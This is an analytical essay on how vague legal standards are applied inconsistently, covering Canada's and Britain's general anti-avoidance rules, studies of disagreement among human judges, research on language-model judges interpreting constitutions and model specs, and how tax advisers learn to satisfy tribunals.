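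Meghji attributed the shift to public anger about companies that don't pay their "fair share". Marshall Rothstein, a retired Supreme Court judge who wrote some of the leading GAAR judgments, said that judges are aware of public opinion and can't stray too far from it if people are to find their judgments credible, though he wouldn't say that it influences them. If public opinion does affect rulings, a vague standard lets doctrine change without new legislation, and judges may apply today's attitudes to a plan that is ten or fifteen years old.

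Meghji told the seminar that a court in Quebec ruled against a scheme that exploited differences between provincial taxes, while a court in British Columbia accepted exactly the same transaction. Differences in law may partly explain the split, because provinces can have their own anti-avoidance rules. British Columbia's appeal court interpreted that province's GAAR in 2017, in what Gowling WLG called the first appellate case on any provincial GAAR.

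More recent decisions have been mixed. Chambers and Partners lists three cases from late 2024 and early 2025 in which the Federal Court of Appeal applied the federal GAAR. Later in 2025, a unanimous panel of the same court rejected the government's case against Quebecor, a media company, according to an article on Mondaq. In February 2026, another unanimous panel reversed the Tax Court and ruled against DAC Investment Holdings. Karlin and Brar (2026), in *Federal Court of Appeal Reverses Tax Court and Applies GAAR*, explain that DAC had moved its legal home from Ontario to the British Virgin Islands to lose its status as a Canadian-controlled private company before realising a gain on shares.

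Blakes' *The First Five FCA Tax Decisions of 2026* (2026) treats the contrast between the DAC ruling and the Tax Court's 57-page analysis as a sign of the inherent uncertainty in GAAR litigation. That is fair from the company's point of view, since it won and then lost on the same facts. But the appeal judges were unanimous, unlike those in PepsiCo's case, so the reversal could reflect a stable difference between the two levels of court, which advisers can learn to predict. In April 2026, DAC asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear a further appeal.

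### Judges who draw the same cases

Researchers can measure disagreement without the selection effect if the judges receive the same cases, or at least the same mix of cases. US immigration courts roughly meet the second condition, because they have commonly assigned asylum claims to the judges in a courthouse more or less at random. The applicant generally has to show a "well-founded fear" of persecution, a standard about as vague as "abusive".

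*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared judges in the same courthouse who heard asylum applicants from the same country. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%. Neither the judges nor the applicants chose which judge heard a case, so it is hard to attribute a gap that large to differences between the claims.

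The two rates imply that if both judges had heard the same cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them. The disagreement could have reached 93% if the strict judge had granted only claims that the lenient judge refused. Most of their colleagues differed by less. But similar rates don't guarantee agreement, since two judges who each grant half of the same cases could disagree about every one.

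Researchers can measure how much judges disagree by giving several of them the same file. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) asked 50 federal judges in the north-eastern United States to propose sentences for the same 20 offenders. In an extortion case, the proposals ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the offender to prison.

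Both studies suggest that legal training alone doesn't make judges agree, but their numbers don't carry over to tax. Immigration judges sit alone, hear a great many cases and often have to decide whether they believe the applicant, whereas PepsiCo's appeal judges worked from undisputed findings of fact. American judges in 1974 could usually impose any sentence up to a legal maximum, so the sentencing study shows what happens with hardly any standard. The judges in that study also knew that nobody would go to prison as a result of their answers. Judges in a GAAR case write long reasons, have to follow earlier decisions and can expect an appeal, all of which should reduce disagreement. But a GAAR applies only to plans that the specific rules have failed to stop, which might increase it.

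Nobody could repeat the asylum study with Canada's GAAR. A researcher would need about 100 cases from each judge to distinguish reliably between one who favours the government 40% of the time and one who favours it 60%. Canadian courts decided 54 GAAR cases in the 25 years to September 2013, and those cases were spread across many judges.

The sentencing study would be easier to copy, since 50 judges each ruling on the same 20 files would produce a thousand rulings. The files could include disputes that the parties had settled. Appeal courts already do something similar when several judges hear one case, but they see only disputes that weren't settled. The 55% disagreement over PepsiCo's royalty therefore comes from about the hardest kind of case. Judges probably disagree much less about blatant schemes, which taxpayers usually have good reason to concede.

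## Do language-model judges apply a written standard consistently?

In the 1974 sentencing study, 50 judges received the same files. Such a test is much easier to run when the judges are language models. Researchers can give several models the same written rule and thousands of conversations, then count how often their verdicts differ. These differences matter because developers use such verdicts to train other models.

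### From a principle to a reward

The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that turn those principles into a model's behaviour.

Training begins with a model that obeys almost any instruction, including harmful ones. A copy of this model criticises each of its answers against one principle drawn at random, and the original revises the answer. After several rounds, each with a fresh principle, developers train a new model on the revised answers. The new model then writes pairs of answers, and a judge model picks the one in each pair that better fits another randomly drawn principle. Those picks supply the reward for reinforcement learning, so the new model comes to favour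 answers that fit the judge's interpretation of the principles.

Some of the ambiguity comes from drafting. When about 1,000 Americans helped Anthropic write principles, the results included "Choose the response that is most worthwhile". Principles can also conflict, as when one calls for the most helpful answer and another for the safest. A court facing such problems can look up what the legislature debated, but a model's constitution usually has no such record. Anthropic's researchers tried using a single, very general principle about the good of humanity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes their admission that this approach "simply leaves the interpretation" to AI systems, and that the interpretation will probably vary by language and era.

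A judge model adds more ambiguity when it applies the principle. It may interpret "minimize harm" as covering only physical injury in one conversation, but hurt feelings or a damaged reputation in the next. The procedure includes no check that a principle is relevant to the conversation, and the judge has no precedent to follow.

### Five models and 56 rules

To measure the resulting disagreement, He and colleagues rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as rules beginning "Your response must". Five open models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) then judged, yes or no, whether a chatbot's responses complied. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and ChatGPT. The models applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations, then the five most divisive rules to the full test set of 5,000. The researchers always took each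 model's most probable answer, so random sampling didn't cause the disagreement.

They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the judges agree and highest when they split evenly. If a share *p* of the judges says yes, the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A four-to-one split gives 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72. A three-to-two split gives 0.97. The judges' six-to-five split over PepsiCo's royalty would give 0.99, just short of the maximum of 1.

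For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The most divisive rule required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. It divided the panel in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81. The next most divisive rule required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". It divided the panel in 86% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.75.

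Five judges who each tossed a coin would also disagree in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.83, so the panel agreed on the equality rule about as often as it would by chance. But the individual models may not have been answering arbitrarily. Most conversations with a chatbot, such as requests for recipes, presumably have nothing to do with equality. One model might pass all of these because they violate nobody's rights, while another fails them all because they don't "clearly recognize" those rights. Irrelevance can't be the whole explanation, though, since the panel divided in only 24% of conversations over a rule to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, which is presumably also irrelevant to most of them.

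He and colleagues also found that the models interpreted rules differently. All five tended to read rules broadly, in line with the rules' apparent purpose, but some did so more than others, and there were a few rules that most models read narrowly. A developer who chooses a judge model therefore also chooses how the constitution is interpreted, probably without knowing it.

A taxpayer may draw a strict judge or a lenient one, but a policy usually trains against the same judge throughout, so disagreement between models won't appear as noise within one training run. It is more likely to make two products trained on the same constitution behave differently. He and colleagues suggest this but didn't train any policies to test it.

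### Telling judges how to read, or rewriting the rule

He and colleagues tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. One, interpretive constraints, leaves the rule's wording unchanged and instructs the judge how to read it. The researchers adapted twelve such instructions from the maxims that American courts use to interpret statutes. Under the "narrow" instruction, a model applies the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. Under "broad", it serves the purpose even at the expense of the words. Under "omitted case", it treats anything the rule doesn't address as outside the rule. All five models on the panel applied each instruction to the five most divisive rules.

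Rule refinement instead changes the text until different readings give the same verdict. Here the researchers replaced the panel with a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, and prompted it with each of the twelve instructions in turn to simulate twelve interpreters. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version, it was given examples of hard cases, and the researchers kept the wording that produced the least entropy. In another, they trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding low entropy and, to a lesser extent, closeness to the original text.

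The table gives average entropy over the 5,000 conversations. For interpretive constraints, it shows the best of the twelve instructions for each rule.

| Rule, shortened | Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | Constraint | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | Constraint | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | Constraint | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Avoid assumptions about the user | Constraint | 0.59 | 0.40 |
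| Show caution | Constraint | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Rewrite | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Respect privacy and property | Rewrite | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Minimise long-term risks | Rewrite | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Respect freedom of thought | Rewrite | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Oppose torture and slavery | Rewrite | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The best constraint reduced entropy by between a quarter and a third. That figure somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because nobody would know beforehand which constraint works best for a rule, and a constraint that helps with one rule can hurt with another. The "omitted case" constraint reduced disagreement on the rule about assumptions about the user from 0.59 to 0.41, but slightly increased it on the rule about human control, from 0.64 to 0.67.

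Rewriting looks far more effective, with reductions of 72% to 95%. But the experiment used one model given twelve prompts, which is a poor substitute for five separately trained models. The panel disagreed about the equality rule more than any other, yet that rule was among the most stable when Qwen2.5-32B applied it under the different prompts, with an entropy of no more than 0.03. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether five models could still disagree about a rewritten rule that one model applies consistently.

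A rewrite can also produce agreement by changing what the rule requires. The torture rule originally required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture. The new version drops that duty and only forbids responses that "promote or condone" torture. Any response unrelated to torture now passes, so judges have less to disagree about.

He and colleagues asked seven people whether the rewrites had substantially changed the rules. For each rewrite in the table, a majority thought it had not. But a majority accepted only one of the five rewrites produced by prompting without reinforcement learning. One of the other four had turned the rule about long-term risks to humanity into a demand for at least one "safety-promoting song or rhyme", which judges should find easy to apply consistently.

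### Stronger judges and longer rulebooks

The panel's models were fairly small, and all date from 2025 or earlier. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used three of the strongest models of its time, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's model spec, a long public document on how the company's models should behave. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini.

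Any two of these judges agreed about 72% of the time on average. That sounds respectable, but judges who flagged responses at random at the same overall rate would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by asking how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the judges covered:

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. The judge o3 found the response compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude found a breach because leaving out established theories made the curriculum inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreements were likewise over what the spec means, rather than careless errors. But they had written the requests to force a choice between two values,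 so the 0.42 figure comes from hard cases, much as the split over PepsiCo did.

The spec's ambiguities may also affect how models behave. Zhang and colleagues compared responses from five OpenAI models. Where the models behaved most differently, a majority of the judges found that all five responses broke the spec in 9.7% of cases, against 0.7% where the models behaved alike. If several different strategies all break the spec, there may be no compliant answer. For example, under the spec, models should assume good intentions but also withhold dangerous information, and they sometimes can't do both when a user asks for risky research details. This is a correlation, though, and difficult requests could cause both divergence and error even under a clear spec.

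Verdicts also change when only the wording of the instruction changes. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges with pairs of equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also gave each judge the same instruction twice to measure how often the judge agreed with itself. Compared with that baseline, rewording reduced agreement by about 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and by about 6 points when they checked a fact. Agreement fell less when judges chose between two passages or two responses. Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs doesn't solve the problem. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which ran each comparison 20 times, an equivalent prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

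Verdicts on "coherent" were unsurprisingly the least stable, because it is a standard. Judges are much more consistent when the test is closer to a rule. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten recent models to compare answers to 600 difficult questions with the known correct answers. They varied the model, the prompt and the amount of reasoning, for a total of 60 set-ups. All 60 produced the same verdict on 429 of the answers. But on the 47 most ambiguous answers, changing only the model changed the verdict 36.5% of the time.

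Judges' rulings also become less consistent as the rulebook gets longer. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six judges on lists of rules from a simplified, 57-rule version of OpenAI's spec. They asked each judge whether a conversation broke any rule on the list, then asked about every rule separately. The two procedures gave conflicting results in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57.

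Part of that increase is arithmetic, because a judge that wrongly finds a breach 1% of the time will find at least one in 44% of conversations if it answers 57 separate questions. But the judges were also more lenient about individual rules when given the whole list. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but no breach when given the whole list. All six judges were also less likely to find a breach of a rule against pursuing unauthorised goals when given the other rules with it.

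The lenient verdict may be right. Courts also read a provision in light of the whole statute, and "be concise" should sometimes give way to a rule about thoroughness. Liao and colleagues object that the judge model balances the rules without disclosing it, so a rule that developers meant to be absolute can become one consideration among many.

### When all the judges agree

He and colleagues treat disagreement mainly as a defect to reduce, though they accept that drafters sometimes have good reasons to leave a rule open. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, worry about the opposite problem, which they call ambiguity collapse. It happens when a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the debate through which people would normally decide the meaning. On their view, the panel divided over "humanity's benefit" because reasonable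 people do too. If all five models had agreed, somebody would still have made a contestable moral choice, but it would have been harder to notice.

The risk grows when many institutions rely on the same few models. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to help it comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". Whether the Bible falls under that law is debatable, but a yes or no from ChatGPT doesn't show that. If every district used the same model, they would all get the same answer, which would look like a consensus.

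Courts also impose one reading on everybody. But when Australia's High Court decided PepsiCo's case four to three, it published the minority's reasons, which later lawyers can use. A verdict of "compliant" from a single judge model includes no dissent. But a training algorithm needs a score for each answer, which leaves no time for debate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often pick one meaning to be useful. A developer who has decided what "harmful" should mean has good reason to want every judge to apply that meaning, and the methods of He and colleagues could help. However, low entropy doesn't show whether the judges are applying the intended meaning or a different one.

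Agreement among judges therefore doesn't show that they are right. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that a judge that gives the same wrong answer under both wordings gets a perfect score for stability. Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Kohli's finding that nine leading judges from seven model families provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, nine independent judges will all be wrong together about once in two million cases, but two independent judges will both be wrong once in 25 cases.

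A study of accuracy can partly measure agreement instead. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that their judges were 96.5% accurate on average, but for 553 of the 600 answers, the "correct" verdict was whatever at least 90% of the 60 judge set-ups had said. People decided only the other 47. The judges had reference answers, so most of the majority verdicts are probably right, but any mistake shared by 54 or more set-ups counted as correct.

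## How do advisers learn what a tribunal or panel will accept?

Advisers can also learn more easily from a judge who rules consistently. Courts publish reasons for their decisions, so advisers can see which facts mattered. Suppose a judge accepts a tax plan because the family also wanted to protect its shares from creditors. The next adviser with a similar plan will ask whether the client has creditors to worry about, and will make sure the file mentions them. The next judge will see the similarity and follow the precedent. After several such cases, advisers routinely include a memo about creditors, even when the client was never worried about them.

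Once advisers know what a tribunal or panel will accept, the standard works much like a rule, as Kaplow predicted, and has the same weakness, because advisers can draft to fit it.

Evidence that a plan is honest becomes less useful to a judge once advisers learn to supply it for abusive plans. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the plans that reach a court are abusive, and that evidence of creditor protection comes with 80% of the honest plans but only 20% of the abusive ones. A judge who sees such evidence can be 80% sure that the plan is honest. Once advisers have learned to supply it, 80% of the abusive plans have it too, and the judge should be only 50% sure, the same as without the evidence. A judge who hasn't noticed the change will go on accepting plans because of that evidence.

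Whether a helpful fact is worth supplying depends on what it costs. If $10 million of tax is at stake and a fact raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the client gains by paying up to $2 million for it, or up to $3.2 million if losing also brings a penalty of 60% of the tax. A memo costs almost nothing, while an office with staff may cost millions. We therefore expect advisers to supply cheap facts first, and tests that depend on expensive facts to stay effective for longer.

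The fullest argument of this kind comes from outside tax. American law often reduces a company's liability for misconduct if the company has an "effective" compliance programme. Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that companies can easily mimic the signs of an effective programme, and that courts struggle to tell whether a programme works, especially after the event. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore reduce its liability with an ethics code and some training. Honest companies pay for programmes too, because they risk harsh treatment if theirs fall short of the industry norm. Her evidence is that such programmes don't seem to reduce misconduct. That is consistent with mimicry, but also with sincere programmes that don't work, and she accepts that most managers probably mean well.

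People can follow a precedent without gaming the standard, since courts publish reasons partly so that people can rely on them. A family that really fears its creditors, and moves its shares in a way that a court has approved, is relying on the law honestly even if it also saves tax. A family with no debts whose lawyer copies the memo is gaming the standard, because the stated fear of creditors is there to sway the judge and has no bearing on what the family is doing. The two files may look identical, so a court decision can show that a method works without showing how often people abuse it.

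A firm can also use a tribunal's ruling on one question to sell a scheme whose validity the tribunal never decided. In 2026 Britain's First-tier Tribunal, which hears most tax appeals first, considered whether a firm called Property118 should have disclosed its schemes for landlords to HMRC. The tribunal decided that the firm did not have to, because obtaining a tax advantage was not the schemes' main purpose, according to Ross Martin's *Property incorporation schemes were not notifiable under DOTAS*. Tax Policy Associates' *Property118’s tribunal win* (2026) reports that the firm then used the ruling as the "hook" to start selling again, although the tribunal had not decided whether the tax savings were valid. Tax Policy Associates has criticised the firm since 2023 and thinks the ruling is vulnerable to appeal, so this is an opponent's account.

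### Supplying a purpose

Under Canada's old primary-purpose test, courts did not consider abuse if the taxpayer had a more important purpose than saving tax. The Government of Canada describes three Tax Court cases in which judges found such a purpose.

In *Swirsky*, one spouse sold the other shares in a family business. The sale refinanced a loan and created losses that the seller could use. The judge accepted that the loan planning was "one of the main purposes" of the transactions, but found that the primary purpose was to keep assets away from creditors, which Canadian lawyers call creditor-proofing. In *McClarty Family Trust*, the court again found that creditor-proofing was the main motive for each step, so the GAAR did not apply.

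*Loblaw* concerned a financial company that made investments through a low-tax country. The judge found that the company had misused an exemption meant for banks, and that saving Canadian tax was clearly one of its purposes. The GAAR would have applied if that had been the primary purpose. The judge decided that making money from the investments and avoiding foreign tax outweighed it, but described this as a close call.

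Avoiding one country's tax can excuse avoiding another's, which seems odd. The government's paper gives the example of a deal that is 40% commercial, 35% about foreign tax and 25% about Canadian tax. If the judge leaves foreign tax out, the commercial purpose outweighs the Canadian tax purpose by 40% to 25%. If the judge counts all tax together, tax outweighs the commercial purpose by 60% to 40%. An adviser could therefore help a plan pass the old test by finding a larger tax saving abroad.

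The Canadian government says that taxpayers frequently give creditor-proofing as their primary purpose, and that its lawyers find this particularly hard to confirm or refute. Advisers may have learned to use this explanation from *Swirsky* and *McClarty*, but it would also be common if many small-business owners have creditors. The government's paper argues for a tighter test and gives no count of such claims before and after the rulings. *Swirsky* and *Loblaw* were also decided under other provisions, so the remarks about the GAAR in those cases were asides, although advisers read such remarks too.

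The cases are good evidence that a second purpose could defeat the old GAAR, but they are weak evidence that anybody invented one. Claiming a second purpose is much less useful under Canada's current test, because the *Swirsky* judge's phrase, "one of the main purposes", now describes a transaction that fails the purpose test.

### Putting the tax step inside a business deal

A taxpayer may not need a non-tax purpose for the tax step if that step is part of a larger transaction that has one. Canadian Pacific needed capital and raised it by borrowing Australian dollars, which were then a weak currency. Lenders charge more interest on a currency they expect to fall, and the borrower can deduct that interest. When the currency falls, the borrower has less to repay.

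The company chose the currency for tax reasons, but the court held that the primary purpose of the borrowing as a whole was to raise capital. The choice of currency was part of the loan, not a separate transaction, so the court could not test its purpose on its own.

A company that replaced an existing loan to get the same deductions could not say it was raising capital, because it would already have the capital. A judge would probably find that it replaced the loan for tax reasons.

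Canadian judges reasoned similarly in *Spruce Credit*. A deposit insurer had to return money to its member credit unions. Refunds of their earlier contributions would have been taxable income for the members. The insurer instead paid them dividends, which they could deduct, and they also deducted the payment they then made to a second insurer. Both the trial judge and the appeal court held that choosing dividends over refunds was not a transaction in itself. The appeal court added that tax could be important to such a choice without being the primary purpose of the payment.

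Packaging clearly mattered under the old law, since it decided two cases. The evidence that companies packaged their plans deliberately is weaker. Canadian Pacific did need the money, and the company that replaces its loan is a hypothetical example the government gave, not a real taxpayer that lost its case. A careful adviser who had read the judgment would still have told a client to choose the currency when first borrowing, and that advice would not have been dishonest.

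### Supplying substance

A memo is cheap to produce, so legislatures sometimes require something more expensive, such as staff and premises. India's Supreme Court took a similar approach when it looked beyond Tiger Global's residency certificates to what its Mauritius companies actually did. *Do Substance Rules Have Substance?* (Gschossmann and Pfrang, 2026) studies how multinational companies respond to such legal requirements in Europe.

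The requirements are part of controlled foreign company rules, which cover profits that a group moves to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. The parent company's country immediately taxes some of those profits, mainly passive income such as interest and royalties, at its own rate. If the parent's rate is 25% and the subsidiary pays 5%, the group owes the other 20%. A substance exemption removes that charge if the subsidiary carries on real economic activity.

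In 2006 the European Court of Justice ruled in *Cadbury Schweppes* that, within Europe's single market, countries could apply controlled foreign company rules only to wholly artificial arrangements. Eleven EU countries had such rules and had to add an exemption. Gschossmann and Pfrang compared multinationals based in those countries with multinationals based in EU countries that had no such rules, from 2002 to 2009. After the ruling, the share of new subsidiaries that affected groups set up in low-tax countries rose by 28%, for example from 10 of every 100 new subsidiaries to about 13. New subsidiaries in high-tax countries showed no corresponding change.

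An EU directive of 2016 then required the fifteen member states without such rules to adopt them, with a substance exemption, by the end of 2018. This time Gschossmann and Pfrang looked at subsidiaries that already existed. They compared those newly subject to the rules with those already subject to them, from 2012 to 2019:

| Outcome | Newly affected subsidiaries in low-tax countries | Sister companies in high-tax countries |
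|---|---|---|
| Personnel costs | substantial, consistent rise | fall |
| Number of employees | modest rise, not in every version of the analysis | fall |
| Fixed assets | no significant change | not part of the main result |

The increases occurred mainly in subsidiaries with the most to gain from the exemption, such as those whose parents faced much higher tax rates, and in those that already had little substance. Gschossmann and Pfrang conclude that groups mostly moved activity between countries rather than creating more, and chose staff over buildings because staff are cheaper to move.

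This is the only one of the methods with statistical evidence across many companies, but the evidence shows that companies responded to the rule, which isn't always gaming. The 2006 ruling removed a tax charge from some low-tax subsidiaries, and any tax cut would attract more of them. New subsidiaries of the affected groups also had more staff and investment in their first three years than those of other groups, so at least some of the substance was real. A group that moves its treasury department to Ireland and has it manage the group's loans there meets the exemption's requirements.

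Personnel costs rose more consistently than headcount, which could mean that groups moved a few highly paid managers, or that they recorded the same people's salaries in a different company. Gschossmann and Pfrang mention the second possibility but can't test it with company accounts. They also suspect that vague words such as "staff" and "premises" leave more room for token compliance than the numerical formulas in the global minimum tax. But they mainly compare groups of companies under the vaguer rules, so their results don't show how much difference a formula would make.

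### Buying a legal opinion

Besides giving the estimate of success that Raskolnikov described, a lawyer's written opinion can protect a taxpayer from penalties if the plan fails. American courts may cancel a tax penalty if the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, and relying on the opinion can help to show both.

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management tried to rely on this protection and failed. It claimed about $106 million in losses for 1997 on shares that another company had contributed to it. The fund had an opinion from the law firm King & Spalding that the losses should stand. In 2004 a federal judge in Connecticut disallowed them and upheld penalties. Among other faults, the opinion assumed that the parties had a business purpose and reasonably expected a profit before tax. Both assumptions were in dispute, and the fund was better placed than its lawyers to know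 whether they were true.

Weaker advice helped taxpayers more in the British case *Outram*, decided in February 2026. The taxpayers had relied on Montpelier, a firm that told them it was not recommending the scheme and that they should take independent legal advice. Kennedys' *HMRC out of time to assess* (2026) explains that the tribunal thought this reliance may have been incautious. The advice might not have been enough to show reasonable care, but it helped to show that the taxpayers had not deliberately misstated their tax. HMRC was therefore too late to collect the tax, because the longer time limit for deliberate errors did not apply.

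Both outcomes are well documented, but we can't infer from them how often opinions work, because when an official sees a respectable opinion and decides not to seek a penalty, there is usually no judgment to read. Buying advice isn't a sign of bad faith, since an honest taxpayer with a difficult question should do so too. It becomes gaming when the client supplies doubtful facts and the lawyer agrees to assume them so that both will have a letter to show the court.

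### Choosing the official, or reaching the drafters

A multinational company can sometimes choose which country's officials will judge its tax plan. In November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published hundreds of leaked advance tax rulings that the accounting firm PwC had obtained in Luxembourg for more than 300 companies. For years, one official, Marius Kohl, had run the office that approved such rulings.

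An adviser who brings many applications to one official can learn that official's limits, much as a litigator learns from judgments. But outsiders couldn't read the Luxembourg rulings until somebody leaked them, so competitors and other governments had no chance to object. One firm had obtained most of the leaked rulings, and they don't show how many plans Kohl turned down or how many plans advisers abandoned after an informal conversation. The leak is strong evidence that companies obtained favourable rulings in bulk, but only suggestive evidence that they went to Luxembourg because of Kohl rather than the country's tax laws and treaties.

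The European Commission had trouble proving that such rulings broke the law. In 2018 it decided that Luxembourg had given illegal state aid to the energy company Engie, partly on the ground that officials should have applied the country's anti-abuse rule. The Court of Justice annulled that decision in December 2023, holding that the Commission generally had to accept Luxembourg's interpretation of its own tax law. An outsider can hardly show that a ruling was too generous if the official who granted it also has the most authoritative view of what the standard means.

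Peter Collins, a partner at PwC in Australia, learned about new laws against multinational tax avoidance before any ruling, because he was advising the Treasury on them in confidence. One of the laws extended the country's GAAR. He shared confidential information with colleagues, and the firm used it to approach multinational companies that the laws would affect. The Tax Practitioners Board barred him from practising as a tax agent for two years, and in 2023 a Senate committee published internal emails that set off a national scandal.

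The emails are better evidence of intent than exists for any of the other methods, because in them advisers discuss what they were doing. But this was a breach of confidence, which can't be mistaken for honest reliance on precedent, and the advisers could not have achieved the same thing by reading published rulings. One case also tells us little about how common such breaches are at other firms that advise governments.

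### Britain's advisory panel

British advisers have had little chance to learn from judgments on the GAAR, so they learn mainly from the opinions of the GAAR Advisory Panel, a group of tax specialists outside HMRC. HMRC's commissioners appoint all the panel's members, including the chair, who leads the recruitment of the others. Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel begins recruiting members* (2013) reported that the first chair, Patrick Mears, expected to recruit at most eight people. The panel's page, *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*, lists six current members, including the chair, Gary Richards.

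HMRC must generally refer an arrangement, or an equivalent one, to the GAAR Advisory Panel before it can cancel a tax advantage under the GAAR. The chair then picks three members, who decide whether, given the tax provisions involved, it was reasonable to enter into the arrangement and to carry it out (GAAR Advisory Panel terms of reference, 2018). They can also reply that they have too little information. If they disagree, they may write separate opinions, but Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) found that members had always agreed on a single opinion.

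The panel's question is simpler than the double reasonableness test that courts apply, so *Dirty dozen*, by the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, calls it "single reasonableness". A court must take the panel's opinion into account but need not follow it. The same applies to HMRC's guidance on the GAAR where the panel has approved it (HMRC, 2020).

Because the two questions differ, an opinion for the taxpayer is worth more than an opinion for HMRC. If the panel finds a plan unreasonable, HMRC must still persuade a court that no reasonable person could disagree. If the panel's three independent specialists find it reasonable, HMRC has to argue that their view was unreasonable. It could try, since the opinion isn't binding, but its case would start out very weak.

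#### The gold scheme of 2017

The panel issued its first opinion on July 18, 2017, on a scheme to pay company directors without income tax. The First-tier Tribunal's *Wired Orthodontics Limited and others v HMRC* (2023) gives the details:

1. The company agreed to buy £300,000 of gold for its two directors.
2. The directors sold the gold at once and used the proceeds to pay the company's bill for it.
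3. The company now owed the directors £300,000, which they later drew out in cash.
4. In return for the gold, the directors promised to pay £300,000, plus inflation, into an employee trust within about ten years.

The directors argued that the promise cancelled out the gold, so they had received no earnings. If the company had put the money in the trust and the trust had lent it to the directors, special rules would have taxed the loan. Tax Journal explained how the scheme got round those rules. One subsection gave relief only if there was no connection with tax avoidance, but a neighbouring subsection for assets such as gold lacked that condition. The panel found that the steps were contrived, that they exploited this slip in the drafting, and that the scheme was not reasonable.

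#### The loan of 2022

The panel first sided with a taxpayer in April 2022. A company had lent its majority shareholder £10.8 million over several years. Britain taxes such a loan if it is still unpaid nine months after the end of the company's financial year. Shortly before each deadline, the shareholder repaid the company with money borrowed from one of its subsidiaries.

According to Pinsent Masons' *GAAR advisory panel backs UK taxpayer in anti-abuse dispute for first time*, the panel thought that the arrangement clearly defeated the policy of the law and exploited a gap in it. It still found the arrangement reasonable because none of the steps was contrived or abnormal, the subsidiary charged commercial interest, and its own loan could give rise to a new tax charge. The subsidiary's loans were later repaid with new money from the parent, but the panel saw no evidence that anyone had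 planned this from the start. It also thought that Parliament's failure to cover loans within a group was too "big and obvious" a gap for the GAAR to fill.

Compared with the gold scheme, this result is strange, because the GAAR closes a small gap that a clever lawyer might find but leaves open a large, obvious one. This makes some sense, since taxpayers can assume that Parliament has noticed an obvious gap and decided to accept it. But an adviser can read the opinion as instructions to use simple steps, charge a market rate of interest, leave some tax charge in place, and have no evidence of a plan for next year's loan. The last condition is very easy to meet, since it only requires people not to write things down. A company that lends money within its group for ordinary reasons would meet the same conditions without trying.

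#### The tally

HMRC's *Tax avoidance* (2017) collection includes an opinion only if HMRC can anonymise it, so any count of the opinions is a minimum. There were four by December 2017. Tax Adviser counted 19 by June 2022, and Tax Journal put the total at nearly two dozen around the time of the first taxpayer win. In its file names, HMRC numbers the two latest inheritance tax opinions, both dated January 30, 2026, as cases 30 and 31. Another opinion followed on July 29, so the panel has considered at least 32 cases if the numbering has no gaps.

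The taxpayer in the 2022 case is the only one known to have won. Later opinions against taxpayers include one from January 2023 on using options to take value out of an estate, and the two from January 2026. Another, from July 2026, concerned disguised pay and the people who enabled the scheme, according to HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026).

The panel's opinions reach beyond the thirty or so cases because HMRC can apply one opinion to everyone who used an equivalent scheme. By the time of its 2020–21 annual report, HMRC had issued more than 3,700 notices on that basis, nearly 200 for each opinion that Tax Adviser counted.

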